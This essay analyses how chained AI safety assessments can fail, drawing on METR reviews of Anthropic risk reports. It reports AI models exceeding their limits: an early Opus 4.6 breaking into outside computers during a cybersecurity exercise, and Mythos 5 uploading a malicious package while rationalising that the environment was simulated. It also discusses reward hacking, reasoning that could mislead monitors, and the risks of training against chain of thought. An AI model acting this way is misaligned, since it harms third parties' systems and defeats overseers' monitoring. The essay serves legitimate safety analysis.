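In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them produce the overall safety assessment of Agent 1, an estimate of how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. Agent 1 then helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

If an agent will do research, its assessment must meet another requirement, which Bowkis and colleagues mention only in a footnote. It must estimate how likely it is that people will be able to check the agent's research well enough to assess the next agent. An honest but sloppy agent could pass the test for scheming and still leave people unable to assess the next agent properly.

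Researchers cannot directly observe whether a future agent will scheme, so they rely on proxies. They give a model honesty tests, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or train a flaw into a weaker model and study what happens. They must then judge what each result implies about the next agent. People would make most of these judgements at first, but agents would gradually take over more.

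### Ten sound studies and one false assumption

Even if every study reports its results correctly, the assessment can be wrong. Suppose ten studies all suggest that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. Suppose also that a single study that wasn't misleading would be enough to stop the developer. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

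or about one in ten million. But suppose they all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If there is a 5% chance that this is false, and all ten studies mislead whenever it is, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. That is nearly 500,000 times as high, although each study on its own is exactly as reliable as before.

| Number of studies | Chance that all mislead if independent | Chance that all mislead with the shared assumption |
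|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

After the first few studies, further studies of the same kind add almost nothing. Testing the assumption itself would help much more. If a test always passed a true assumption and had a 20% chance of passing a false one, a pass would reduce the 5% chance that the assumption is false to about 1%.

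Someone has to notice a shared assumption before they can account for it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, which would be fairly easy to spot. Other connections are harder to find, because a group of studies can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, whether three studies mislead could depend on two coin tosses. Study A misleads if the first coin lands heads, study B if the second does, and study C if the two coins match. Any two of these studies are independent, so checking them in pairs would reveal nothing wrong. But all three mislead whenever both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth of the time expected if all three were independent.

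Some studies might be valid only for models that can't manipulate their own training. If the next agent learns to do this, those studies would all stop being valid at once.

One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and how likely each assumption is to hold. Engineers have proposed this method for other kinds of safety case. In the example, it would give the right answer of 5%, but only if somebody had included the assumption. A developer could also ask an agent to pick a few key studies, so that people had fewer connections to consider, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

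### A survey of 16 people

Developers already publish assessments of this kind, although people still write them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to rule much out, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to the report, none of the participants thought it could.

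METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not follow up with those whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

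The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because it referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". This could have biased all sixteen answers in the same direction, much as a shared assumption could bias ten studies. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems, but thought it was a significant problem that the lowest answer covered such a wide range.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but AI could speed up research dramatically without doing that, for instance by handling all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought this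 was probably mostly because of AI, which Anthropic's researchers used chiefly as an assistant. The speed-up involved much newer models, so it does not prove that the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was wrong.

The review caught several errors, but when METR (2026) published it in May, METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own test results, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

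Some of METR's reassurance thus came from deployment. This was a safe way to learn about Opus 4.6 if the model could not cause such a catastrophe, but a model capable of causing one would have endangered the public for months before the review came out.

### An incident that took seven months to find

METR (2026) had already reviewed an assessment of the same model's sabotage risk in March, and had again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought the tests might be less reliable if the model could recognise them. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

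An incident had in fact occurred before the release, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computers during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but somebody had configured the exercise wrongly. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three involving later models, but the scan missed some of the relevant transcripts, so Anthropic did not find this one until August. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

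METR's statement was still true, because the January incident happened in testing, not in public use. Anthropic finds this case less worrying than the other three, partly because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task. The incident also has little bearing on whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe. But it shows that "no known incidents" is weak evidence when nobody has looked thoroughly.

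Anthropic says its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic's researchers later edited the transcript of that incident to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

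### The comparison with ordinary science

That correction supports Carlsmith's view that much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong, but the researchers had the transcripts and could change one detail at a time, so they found the error fairly quickly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith wants to start by automating research that people can check this way.

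He compares this kind of alignment research with biology, physics and computer science. If AI systems are already doing good work in those fields, people will presumably have found ways to evaluate it, and he sees no special reason why the same methods would fail for similar work in alignment. He is less confident about work that is more like philosophy or predicting the future, where people have a worse record.

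The comparison with biology is fair for questions about existing models. But reviewers in biology have passed many errors that later experiments exposed. This record shows that biologists eventually get reliable results, not that they get them before anyone has to act on them. A developer deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model needs the assessment to be right by the time it decides.

Anthropic's next experiment also shows a difficulty with this method. Its researchers built a simulated version of the exercise to see how newer models would behave in a similar situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. To remove this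 doubt completely, it would have to let the models act freely on real systems.

### Small steps

Another reply is that developers can avoid a single decisive test by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. An error in an assessment should then show up as minor misbehaviour in a model too weak to do much damage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 uses experience with earlier models as part of its case. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar hope for the chain of agents, in which each agent would have to solve only a slightly harder problem than the one before.

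The cybersecurity incidents fit this reply quite well. The models did real but limited damage, and Anthropic responded by adding tests and new monitoring. Another of its simulations shows that researchers can sometimes learn about a danger without risking it. Anthropic recreated part of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's production models repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

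Small steps help only if people find an error before taking many more steps. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the company's internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At that pace, at least four more models could finish in seven months. If each helped to assess the next, the original error could affect all their assessments before anyone discovered it.

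Some errors also stay hidden until a model passes a certain level of ability. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may work well until the model can write reasoning that misleads it, and then fail without warning. Anthropic found an early sign of this when it tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. One type of monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

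### One claim that supports many others

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 relies on a shared assumption much like the one in the arithmetic. The report's first claim, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing things covertly. The evidence includes tests in which the models struggled to reason without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims fail if this one is false.

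Stating the assumption openly is better than leaving readers to find it, but the evidence for the assumption depends partly on the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic has mishandled before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that let the training reward depend on some of this reasoning. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models, including Opus 4.6. Such an error could teach models to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would weaken every study that relied on reading it.

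Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. This seems sensible, since the incidents were evidence that its methods could miss things, even if nobody could say which step of the argument was wrong.

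The report's main misalignment scenario also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, as thezvi points out. It covers an AI that deliberately undermines safety research, but not one that gets the research wrong while trying to help.

### Who can check

Outsiders have access to much less of the evidence in alignment research than in other sciences, where the person who finds an error is often a rival with the same evidence. A trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to thezvi, had not done so. METR reviewed the February report, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

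METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was less open, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.
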